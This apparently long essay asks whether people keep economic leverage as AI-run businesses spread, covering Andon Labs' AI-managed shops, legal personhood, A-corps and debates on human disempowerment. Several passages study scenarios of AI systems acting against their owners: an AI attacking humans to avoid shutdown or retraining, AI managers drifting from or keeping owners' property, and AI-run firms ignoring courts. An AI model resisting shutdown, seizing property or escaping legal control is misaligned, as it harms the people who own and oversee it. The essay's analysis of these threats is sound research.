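Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which AI-designed computer games beat human ones, measured what buyers would pay for human involvement. In the first study, 296 people each designed three games. They started from a plain game, such as one with falling blocks, and sent an AI coding agent three rounds of messages on how to improve it, trying out the result after each round. For the AI-designed games, another model got a single request to make the plain game more creative and fun. It sent one message to the same coding agent and could not test the result.

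Participants then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a redesigned game instead of the plain one. A spinner picked a random price, and they bought the game only if the price was below their limit, so they had no reason to misstate that limit. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. In two further studies, 180 creative professionals designed games and 549 new participants bought them. The professionals had expected their games to beat the AI's by 17 cents.

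Across the studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and buyers who knew offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

The result is bad news for people who hope to be paid for their taste in software. It is weaker evidence about the handmade goods that Imas has in mind, because an AI agent wrote the code for every game in the experiment, including those that people designed. If any AI involvement makes a product feel easy to copy, as the art prints suggest, none of these games could have earned the premium for a unique human work.

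Any preference for work done by people, however strong, would come from human buyers. An AI-run café has a reason to employ a barista whom customers like, but only while it wants those customers' money. A steel mill that sells to a robot maker has no such reason. People could also sell services such as haircuts to one another, but that alone would give them nothing that an AI-run power company wants. They could pay for electricity only if some of their customers had income from AI-run firms, perhaps as shareholders or landowners.

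### What AI-run shops still needed people for

A few small businesses already have AI managers. The startup Andon Labs set up the first with Anthropic in 2025, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a checkout tablet. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, chose the stock and set the prices. It requested physical work by email, and Andon Labs employees came to fill the shelves.

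The shop lost money at first. By December 2025, newer models and better tools had mostly ended its weekly losses, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). But people still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and the AI had to check with a person before it bought anything. People also had to correct its mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract for January onions at a fixed price until an employee mentioned a 1958 law that bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

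In 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI manager called Luna a $100,000 budget, a credit card and a store in San Francisco. The founders had to sign the three-year lease themselves, and their staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Luna interviewed and hired two people. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that attendants greet customers and restock shelves. Luna also relied on people for some of its stock. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, mentions consignment deals, in which a shop pays the supplier only after a sale, and relationships with local artists.

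Andon Labs legally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Luna's authority over them is also limited. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

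Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by an AI called Mona. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for staff. Mona was worse at judging what a kitchen needs. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own report of its mistakes. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and when the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

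The café also needed people's money. By May it had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). In November it was still making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. A café with so few customers might fail under any manager, but an AI manager can be expensive. For now, Andon Labs keeps such businesses going partly because it wants to learn from them.

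These businesses can't operate without people to do physical work, but each worker has very little bargaining power because so many others could do the same job. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical tasks. It opened in February 2026 and within two weeks reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries. Signing up is easy, and the number of sign-ups doesn't show how much work was available, but many people could replace a barista who asked an AI manager for double pay.

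The café's baristas also have less secure jobs than those at Starbucks, if Imas is right that Starbucks hires baristas because customers like being served by a person. Mona needs baristas because nobody has found software that can operate the coffee maker, as Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson joked at a business conference in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg. An engineer could solve that problem even if customers preferred human baristas.

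### Sites, power and permits

An AI-run firm that no longer hires anyone still needs a site for its machines, electricity, metals that somebody has to mine, and often water for cooling. Private owners hold much of the land. In many countries the state owns the minerals underground, while in the United States they often belong to whoever owns the surface. Utilities supply power and water, but they could also become AI-run, so people can't count on being the only ones able to withhold electricity.

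A government keeps its power over permits even when land is sold, so after every farmer in a county has sold their land, the council can still decide what a firm may build there. But permits give people leverage only if officials are free to refuse them. Mona got its permits by applying for them, like any other café manager, and officials who must approve every application that follows the rules can't use permits to bargain.

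Local governments sometimes refuse data centers, often because of their demand for water and power. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data center that needed the city to annex its site and supply it with water. The vote protected the city's water, but the developer switched the design to air cooling and pursued the project outside the city limits.

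A town's bargaining power therefore depends on how good the firm's next-best site is. If building elsewhere would cost the firm $20 million more, the town can ask for up to $20 million in taxes or cheap electricity. If it asks for more, the firm will build elsewhere, even though every data center needs land. Towns could demand far more if they all refused together, as Emerson's weaker parties do when they form a coalition. But each town would be tempted to accept a data center for the tax revenue, and a national government that wants more data centers could overrule the towns or offer its own land.

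Firms can also try to depend less on local communities. Some developers build their own power plants next to their data centers, so they don't need the local grid, though they still need fuel and a site. Others have proposed data centers in orbit, where there are no neighbors to object. Murphy suggested in 2016 that people could deal with robots in space by assigning property rights to parts of it. A reader of Murphy's blog replied that robots already using an orbit would have the better claim to it and be best placed to defend it. Where no person can go, the value of a property right depends on someone's ability to enforce it from the ground.

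### Chips and robots without people

To become independent of human labor, AI-run firms would also have to make their own chips and robots, which is much harder than running a café. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has been able to supply the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it depends on specialized makers of mirrors and lasers. People install and repair this equipment. Even if AI-run firms automated all but one step, people could still halt production by refusing to do that step.

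Petersson's forecast sounds much more optimistic. According to Lichtenberg, he said at the June conference that AI was zero years away from replacing people in a vending machine business, perhaps two years away at a company like Walmart, and five in health care. But in the office shop he helped set up, people had still carried in the goods and filled the shelves. His estimate of zero years makes sense for the decisions in such a business, but not for the physical work. His company also sets up AI-run businesses, so he has an interest in predicting that AI will replace people soon.

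AI may weaken workers' bargaining power before it can do their jobs, by reducing the skill those jobs require. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) recounts an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. A team with help from Claude completed more tasks, and worked faster, than a team that had only the internet. If the same happens in chip factories, firms will still need people to repair the machines, but they will be able to choose from many more workers.

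AI-run firms that still need human workers could also outlast them in a dispute. If everyone who makes chips went on strike and a fifth of existing chips wore out each year, AI-run firms would still have about half their chips after three years, and could use them to look for ways to replace the strikers. A town that depends on AI-run farms would run out of food long before that. Electricity is different, because a data center needs a constant supply and can store only a little. The people who keep the grid running could put pressure on AI-run firms within hours, but only while the grid still needs people.

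## What AI-run suppliers need from human law

Once a machine can repair power lines, a power company no longer needs line crews. Courts are harder to replace, because a judgment has no effect unless police, banks and other firms act on it. People may therefore still control legal standing after their labor and land have lost much of their bargaining value.

A steel mill that sells to a robot maker relies on property law to recover a stolen furnace or borrow against a furnace it owns, and on contract law to make the robot maker pay for steel already shipped. A bank account lets strangers pay the mill, and limited liability means its investors can lose only what they put in.

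Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use a simple game to show why contracts matter. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so the trade never happens. If a court makes the cheater pay damages, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

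The mill also needs protection from seizure by governments as well as thieves. Salib and Goldstein cite the Inquisition in Portugal, which took all the property of its victims, many of them merchants. Foreign traders grew reluctant to deal with Portuguese partners because they couldn't collect a debt from someone in prison.

### Who signs today

AI systems have none of these rights. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that a person must hold the legal identity, bank account or digital keys for any AI agent that does business. A shell company doesn't remove this need, since it still has human directors or beneficiaries. Andon Labs' founders had to sign the lease for the San Francisco shop their AI manages. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human beings.

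Between those signatures, people may have little to do. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can make a binding contract for a company even if no person reviews it. An AI-run firm therefore needs people to found it, sit on its board and open its account, but not to approve each purchase of ore.

This gives the individual signer very little bargaining power. If legal standing is worth $1 million a year to the steel mill, but thousands of people would serve as its director for $5,000, the mill will pay about $5,000. Only a legislature can withhold standing from the mill altogether, and legislatures compete too. A company can usually choose where to register, and other states and countries generally recognize the registration.

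### Companies with no people in them

The simplest way for an AI-run firm to get legal standing is to have a human owner in name only. This person holds all the shares and promises to sign whatever the software recommends. The arrangement relies on this promise, and the owner could break it and take the money.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that US law may not require even that owner. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a kind of firm whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules by private agreement:

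1. A person founds an LLC as its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The software is still not a legal person, but the company is, so the software can own property and make contracts through it.

Under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the founder could draft the company's terms to avoid this rule, or set up two LLCs that own each other. Critics doubt that judges would accept either arrangement, and a legislature could rule out both by requiring every company to have a living owner. Wyoming and Tennessee have moved somewhat in the other direction. Arbel and colleagues point to the two states' laws on "decentralized autonomous organizations", companies that can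 leave some of their governance to an algorithm.

### A company designed for AI managers

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to solve a practical problem. AI agents copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear, so after an accident it may be impossible to tell which AI caused it.

An A-corp can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Identifiable people must own it, and a public registry lists them. The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, and the law treats an act as the company's only if it carries a signature made with that key. The manager can issue weaker keys to other AI systems, such as a key that only allows inspecting the company's network or one that allows spending up to $100. A supplier can check in the registry that the agent placing an order is authorized to do so.

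The A-corp is supposed to make AI managers respond to fines, whatever their goals. Whether a manager's goal is to discover drugs or sell snacks, it needs money and computing power, which the company owns and a court can take. It therefore has reason to obey the law and to give the company's keys only to systems that share its goals. Companies that are careless with their keys lose their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring AI agents that take significant actions in public to register, and punishing businesses that deal with unregistered ones.

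Human owners could still take all the money out and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might prefer to pay a successful AI manager a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals.

They would also give owners limited liability, at least at first, which creates a loophole. In a paper presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that owners can split a business into many thinly funded companies because AI entities cost almost nothing to create. For example, if a firm has 100 delivery robots and $5 million, and one robot causes $1 million of damage, the victim can recover the full amount. If each robot instead has its own company with $50,000, the victim gets only $50,000. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company has too little capital,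 but victims would have to win that argument case by case.

Arbel and colleagues also consider whether A-corps would speed up human disempowerment by gathering wealth under AI control. They answer that without A-corps, much of the gains from automation may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and pay people an income. Voters could ban AI from critical industries, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good record.

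The registry would make such taxes easier to collect, but this answer assumes that governments will keep serving voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, since states have served people partly because they needed their work and taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from A-corps would have more to fear from the A-corps leaving than from its citizens.

### When nobody owns the AI

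In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) asks what should happen when an AI system's owner can't be found. He imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, emails them to subscribers and takes payments. It would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared. An AI tax preparer with no traceable owner might avoid tax and so undercut its competitors. The economist Tyler Cowen has warned that people could renounce ownership of an AI to avoid tax but keep using it.

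Fagan would apply old property rules. An AI that investigators can trace to its creator would belong to that creator. If they can't trace it, it would go to the owner of the private server it runs on or, if it runs in a large provider's cloud, to the first person who gains decrypted access and takes custody. When an AI isn't worth the trouble of capturing, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

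Under these rules, anyone who broke into the software of an ownerless steel mill could lawfully keep the mill. Its AI would have good reason to find a human owner, so the law would make people useful to it. But if the AI can keep the bounty hunters out, the rule gives it little reason to find one.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have passed or considered laws denying that AI can be conscious, be a legal person or have moral status. They did so before any AI-run firm had sought rights.

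| State | What the measure says | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reserves legal personhood for human beings | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bars government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Bars courts and government bodies from recognizing AI, land, water or plants as legal persons | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood but leaves companies' status alone | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026, then stalled |
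| Ohio | Denies AI personhood, management jobs and property | Pending in mid-2026 |
| Missouri | Denies AI legal status, corporate roles and property | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Says AI can't be a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

Tennessee, South Carolina and Washington also had bills pending in June. The Oklahoma bill's last recorded action was on April 21, according to Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, hopes to bring back some of his ideas on AI, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. The European Parliament floated the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017, but it never became law.

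Most of these measures would hardly affect an AI-run supplier. The steel mill doesn't need its software to be a legal person, because the company already is one. According to BillTrack50's summary, Oklahoma's bill states that it doesn't change the legal status of corporations, associations or partnerships.

Ohio's bill goes further and would call AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all legal purposes, according to Meeker's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (2025). It would also stop companies from appointing an AI to a management or staff role, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). That ban would outlaw an openly AI-run firm, but probably not one with a human manager who approves everything the software recommends. To catch such a firm, regulators would have to check whether the manager actually makes the decisions.

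### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want lawmakers to do the opposite and let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Their reason is human safety, and it doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

The argument starts with an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the law allows this. The AI knows this, so it has reason to disable humans first. If neither side attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

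A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right would burden people without benefiting them, so an AI would expect them to repeal it.

In ordinary trade, people might give an AI computing time in return for a new vaccine, and each side gains 3 from each exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. An AI that can own what it earns and enforce its contracts therefore has a reason to leave people alone, and people have a reason to respect its rights.

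Salib and Goldstein support this with research on people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the communities in these studies could go on being useful to each other, and it is uncertain whether people and AI could.

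### What happens when the gains shrink

The figure of 1,667 assumes that the last exchange is worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein write that if the parties cared less about later gains, they would generally just need more exchanges. But if the value of the exchanges falls fast enough, no number of them will do. If each is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, all of them together are worth 3/*d*:

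| Fall in value from one exchange to the next | Value of all future exchanges |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 0.06% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300 |

The same arithmetic applies if the gains from trade shrink because machines are getting better at what people do. If the gains fall by 0.03 percent with each exchange, peace is at first worth twice as much to the AI as attacking. After about 2,300 exchanges, the value of each exchange has halved, and so has the total value of those that remain. From then on, the AI would do better to attack, however much it had already earned from trade.

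If people can see that day coming, they have reason to attack before it arrives, and the AI has reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed end, and that the rights will "do little good if human comparative advantage runs out".

They expect this advantage to last longer than many people think, depending on what AI systems lack. An AI that lacks chips but has plenty of energy might pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. An AI that lacks energy would rather have the energy that people use.

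Fear of damage could keep the peace even without trade. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer to divide everything peacefully. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the AI side had a 95 percent chance and the war destroyed only 5 percent of resources, it could expect about 90 percent from fighting and people could expect about 5 percent. A peaceful deal would still be better for both, but it could leave people with as little as about 5 percent.

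*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a reason for peace that doesn't depend on trade with people. It proposes giving AI systems ownership of the computing resources they need and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The systems would then keep the bargain partly because the law protects them from one another. The steel mill, for example, needs protection from a robot maker that might seize its furnaces. But this argument works only if AI-run firms can't keep the laws that protect them from one another while dropping those that protect people.

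### Whether rights give leverage away

Others oppose granting AI systems legal standing. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) call personhood for today's most advanced systems "both unjustified and disastrous" and recommend keeping natural persons in control. A firm that needs a human owner, director or account holder remains at least partly under human control. If its software could own the assets itself, people would lose that control, and the software could use the assets to gain more power.

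Salib and Goldstein reply that the law can't threaten an AI with a fine unless the AI owns property it could lose. They would pair AI rights with duties, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence and on self-improvement without human oversight. They admit that an AI could still use its wealth to grow until it no longer needed or feared people. But they think an AI capable of this would also be dangerous without rights, and would then have less reason to wait before acting against people.

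The proposal's two aims conflict. People have leverage over an AI if they can cancel its rights whenever they like, but the AI can count on the gains from future trade only if people give up that power. Making the rights conditional helps, because an AI that breaks a rule can then lose its property while one that obeys is safe. That would let people punish crimes, but it wouldn't give them leverage to get cheaper electricity from a law-abiding power company.

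Giving an AI legal rights need not stop people from switching it off if it is dangerous. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that US law could recognize an AI as a person and still allow people to suspend it, provided they stored its weights and state so that they could restart it. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Being able to switch an AI off gives people more power over it than any fine would, but only while they can physically reach the system.

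### Trading without courts

AI-run firms might also build substitutes for human law. In Xu's proposal, an AI agent creates its own digital identity without government approval on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. When it hires another agent, it puts the payment into a "smart contract", a program that holds the money and releases it on proof that the work is done. Agents also build public records of their performance and can pledge their reputation as collateral for a loan.

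Smart contracts work best when a computer can check the result, as with a calculation. To confirm that steel has arrived and is of the right grade, a smart contract has to rely on a sensor or an inspector, and somebody may tamper with the sensor or bribe the inspector. Reputation has limits too. If an agent's good name will earn it only 100 in future profits, it has little reason to repay a loan of 1,000.

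The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbors in close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal norms rather than law. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such norms would work in a huge economy of strangers. But AI-run firms could look up a stranger's whole record before every deal, so the size of the economy may matter less to them than to people. Merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne used private judges, and a trader who ignored a judgment similarly risked losing future business. The merchants still relied on the counts of Champagne for safe passage to the fairs.

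AI-run firms would need physical protection as well. Xu expects agents to pay for computing power and electricity in digital currency, but the chips and power stations are located in some country. A smart contract can transfer a digital certificate for a furnace, but if the local court recognizes another owner, the police will help that owner take the furnace. A government can also order a utility to cut off a data center, or punish banks that exchange an unregistered firm's digital currency for dollars.

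These measures work as long as the firms need something from businesses that obey the law. Firms in a closed machine economy would need nothing from such businesses, so they could ignore a court order unless the state could still enter their sites and shut the machines down.

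## The case that ownership matters more than being needed

The law also protects shareholders whether or not they are useful to anyone. If people own the steel mill and the robot maker, the two firms can trade with each other indefinitely, but those sales are only intermediate steps, and the profits still go to people. On this view, it hardly matters whether AI-run firms need human customers.

After ten years in the earlier example of fast growth, AI-run firms sold 121 to people and 10,240 to one another, so people bought about 1 percent of the total. If the firms made a 10 percent profit on all these sales, their owners could claim 1,036, more than eight times what people were spending. People's share of sales would be tiny only because the owners left most of their profits in the firms.

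### Why a firm would stop paying its owners

Paul Christiano questioned Andrew Critch about the production web, Critch's imagined group of automated companies that end up trading without people. He asked why a company whose AI does what the shareholders want would come to pursue production for its own sake. In his view, such a company could automate fully, trade with the others and be just as efficient as they are. Competition would make it produce and save a great deal, but its owners could still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, an AI that served its owners would work as hard to secure those supplies as it did to build factories.

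Critch answered that an AI system serves its owners only to some degree, and that small shortfalls add up. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to carry on without them, even if it warns that it will then serve them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 is almost 1, but multiplying it by itself a million times gives practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of what the owners wanted and the losses compounded, about 37 percent would be left after 10,000 decisions.

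Christiano replied that an AI isn't serving its owners if it keeps them content from day to day while drifting from what they really want, or if it takes their property and won't give it back when they ask. He considered this a standard example of what AI safety researchers already try to prevent, so he thought the remedy was to build AI that does what its owners want. Critch thought an extra researcher would do more good by working out how companies and countries could agree to slow down together.

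Christiano has the better argument about money specifically. Losses compound only if nobody corrects them, and a shareholder who knows nothing about steel can see that the dividend has stopped. But a missing dividend is not necessarily a warning sign at a fast-growing company, because shareholders earn more by leaving their money in. They might not find out whether the company still serves them until they ask for their money, perhaps decades later.

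Competition wouldn't force owners to spend nothing on themselves either. Christiano thought that looking after human interests would reduce efficiency very little, and the steel-and-robots loop supports this. Owners who spend 1 percent of their profits on themselves grow by 66 percent a round instead of 66.7, so they would fall to half the size of a rival that spends nothing after about 173 rounds. Everybody would run out of ore long before then, because even the slower firms would have grown by a factor of about 10^38.

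Carl Shulman, who also took part in the exchange, doubted that governments would stand by while the production web killed everyone. He expected loyal AI advisers to warn the leaders of the United States, China and a few other powers that they would die too, and he thought such a small group could probably reach an agreement. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance this century that competing cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humanity died out.

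### Who would collect the profits

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ask which people would end up with the money. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate unless wars or taxes intervene, but they think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, the return on owning them falls and wages rise. In developed countries, the share of income going to owners of capital has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

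Robots that need no human labor would remain useful however many there were. The owners' share of income would then rise toward 100 percent, and Piketty would be right about the future. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the most patient savers among the people who were richest when the change began, or among their heirs. Small investors would miss much of the growth because young companies are usually private. Private firms already hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

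Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to agree on it because capital can move between them. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5 percent return, but in less than a year at a 100 percent return.

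On the argument so far, people as a group have nothing to worry about, because every dollar of profit goes to some person. But Trammell and Patel largely assume this. In his reply, *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists their unstated assumptions, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that everyone keeps respecting private property at any scale. He agrees that the conclusion follows if all these assumptions hold.

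In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubted that AI could become so capable and still remain under human control and under property law as people understood it in 2025. He thought it more realistic that people would lose control of such systems. If people kept control and machines made everything plentiful, he expected ideas about property to change considerably. He also asked whether it would matter who owned the robots if everybody had every material thing they wanted.

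That question assumes that somebody would supply the people who own nothing. Cheap robots don't guarantee that, because a robot works for whoever controls it. Thompson's doubt about the law is harder to dismiss, though the change could go in either direction. Voters might decide to treat the robots as common property, or the firms might stop recognizing human shareholders.

### What became of the landed aristocracy

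Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose their hold on the economy even if they started out owning all the capital and nobody used force. His main case is the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of what counted as capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investment, so they should have been perfectly placed to own the factories as well. Over the next 100 to 200 years they became minor players at best, peacefully in many countries. Millidge gives five reasons:

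1. **Capital changes form.** Wealth had meant farmland, and then factories and railways earned far more. In an AI economy the valuable assets may be computing power, AI systems or things nobody can yet name, and the owners of today's assets may be slow to switch.
2. **Nobody can buy a slice of everything.** An index fund holds the big companies of the day, while most of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in. Some founders need only a small loan before they can expand out of their own profits.
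3. **Owners can't capture all the value.** A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the tenant's surplus. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Independent AI systems would keep some of what they produced with human capital in the same way.
4. **Growth dilutes old fortunes.** If newcomers get even a small part of the value in each round, they own some of the capital in the next round, and the old owners' share keeps shrinking.
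5. **Owners don't run their firms.** Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do. AI managers would also be faster and probably smarter than the owners, so people could lose control long before they lost their shares.

Millidge thinks people would probably live much better than now for decades or even centuries, while their share of the economy fell toward zero.

### How much a small leak matters

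Millidge illustrates dilution with a leak of 1 percent. If owners lose 1 percent of their share each round, then after *n* rounds they have

remaining share = 0.99^*n*

and half is gone after about 69 rounds. If a round is a human generation of 30 years, this takes about two thousand years. If a round is a month, it takes less than six.

This calculation lets newcomers take 1 percent of everything the owners have. The leak is much slower if newcomers take only a fraction *q* of the new wealth that the owners' capital produces, and the owners keep what they had before. Once the economy has grown to *G* times its original size, the old owners' share is

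remaining share = 1 / *G*^*q*

| Part of the new wealth that newcomers take | Economy's growth before the old owners' share halves | Old owners' wealth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10^30 times | more than 10^29 times |
| 10% | 1,024 times | 512 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

No economy will grow by a factor of 10^30 on one planet, so by this calculation a 1 percent leak is harmless. With a 50 percent leak, the owners would lose their majority once the economy had quadrupled, although they would be twice as rich. Millidge thinks existing owners probably get less than half of new value today, so his argument doesn't depend on the 1 percent figure.

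So far, however, the value that existing owners miss has gone to other people, as when industrialists grew richer than aristocrats. People as a whole would lose ground only if AI systems could own wealth, as Salib and Goldstein propose, or could at least spend a firm's money on their own goals without its owners stopping them. Millidge therefore recommends preventing independent AI systems from copying themselves, doing business and supporting themselves. He sees little economic reason to build such systems when obedient ones are available.

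Loyal AI would also weaken Millidge's other reasons. A reader of his essay observed that the aristocrats would have done very well if a fixed share of all industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. People whose AI systems were that loyal would also know as much about the new industries as anyone else. Millidge's argument therefore depends on the same disputed question as Critch's, whether the AI systems that manage people's wealth would really work for them.

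British records only partly fit Millidge's story. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, studied the estates that hereditary peers left when they died. The peers' wealth began to fall only after the First World War, well over a century after the first factories, and Bond and Morton found no link between that wealth and the price of farmland. They also think tax avoidance played a larger role than earlier historians had assumed, so some of the missing wealth may never have left the families. These findings don't contradict Millidge's claim about shares, because a peer could keep his fortune while industrialists built bigger ones.

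The aristocrats' habits may also have held them back. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, propose that middle-class parents, whose work required effort and skill, raised patient and hard-working children, while families that lived on rents cultivated a taste for leisure. If so, the aristocrats fell behind partly because they were less willing to put off enjoyment. Human owners could avoid that mistake if their AI advisers kept reinvesting for them, as Trammell and Patel's forecast about patient savers also suggests.

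### Whether losing ground is bad

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, agreed with most of Millidge's argument but drew a different lesson from it. He replied that aristocrats were individuals with no single interest in keeping everyone else out of power. Many gained personally from industrial reforms, and some became industrialists. People today could likewise benefit individually from bringing AI into the economy, even if humanity's share of wealth and influence declined. Barnett added that this decline need not be bad if AI systems deserve a say in the future, as human children do.

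His point about individual interests makes Millidge's forecast more likely. If each owner gains from the change, hardly anyone has a reason to resist it, just as each owner of an ore deposit has good reason to sell. Whether the result is bad depends partly on what people care about. They could accept a shrinking share of a growing economy if they mainly want to live well, but not if they want humanity to direct its own future. Another commenter asked Barnett whether he was proposing to surrender in advance to whoever took over.

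Barnett's case also requires the decline to stay peaceful. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defines "peaceful human disempowerment" as a loss of relative wealth and influence without major violence, and excludes cases where people lose all their rights. A small and weak group of owners would depend on everyone else to leave their property alone.

### Who makes the firm pay

In a February 2026 essay on what economists take for granted, Kulveit wrote that owning something often comes down to a row in a database that a state or company maintains. The row means something because the state can find out who has broken the rules and has the force and the will to act against them. Assuming that property is stable therefore means assuming something about who holds power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, compared human property claims on a superintelligent AI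 to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

Trammell and Patel reply that people can have power without being necessary for production if they can destroy things. Technology may spread that ability widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. Kulveit objected that a virus kills people and does little harm to a state that runs on machines. A state that feared its citizens in this way would also have a reason to want fewer of them, whereas an employer facing a strike wants its workers back.

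A more promising answer is that AI systems would uphold human property for their own benefit. In *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared people in a robot economy to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so above all they need neighbors who respect their property. He thought people could be safe if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people.

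In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi explains why robots might do that. Alaska's wealth is worth about $1 trillion, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and could easily win a war over it, but people would then wonder who was next and stop investing. Soviet industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks seized most factories and land, he says, though there was also a civil war at the time. AI systems that owned property would have similar reasons to leave human owners alone, even if human labor was worthless. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

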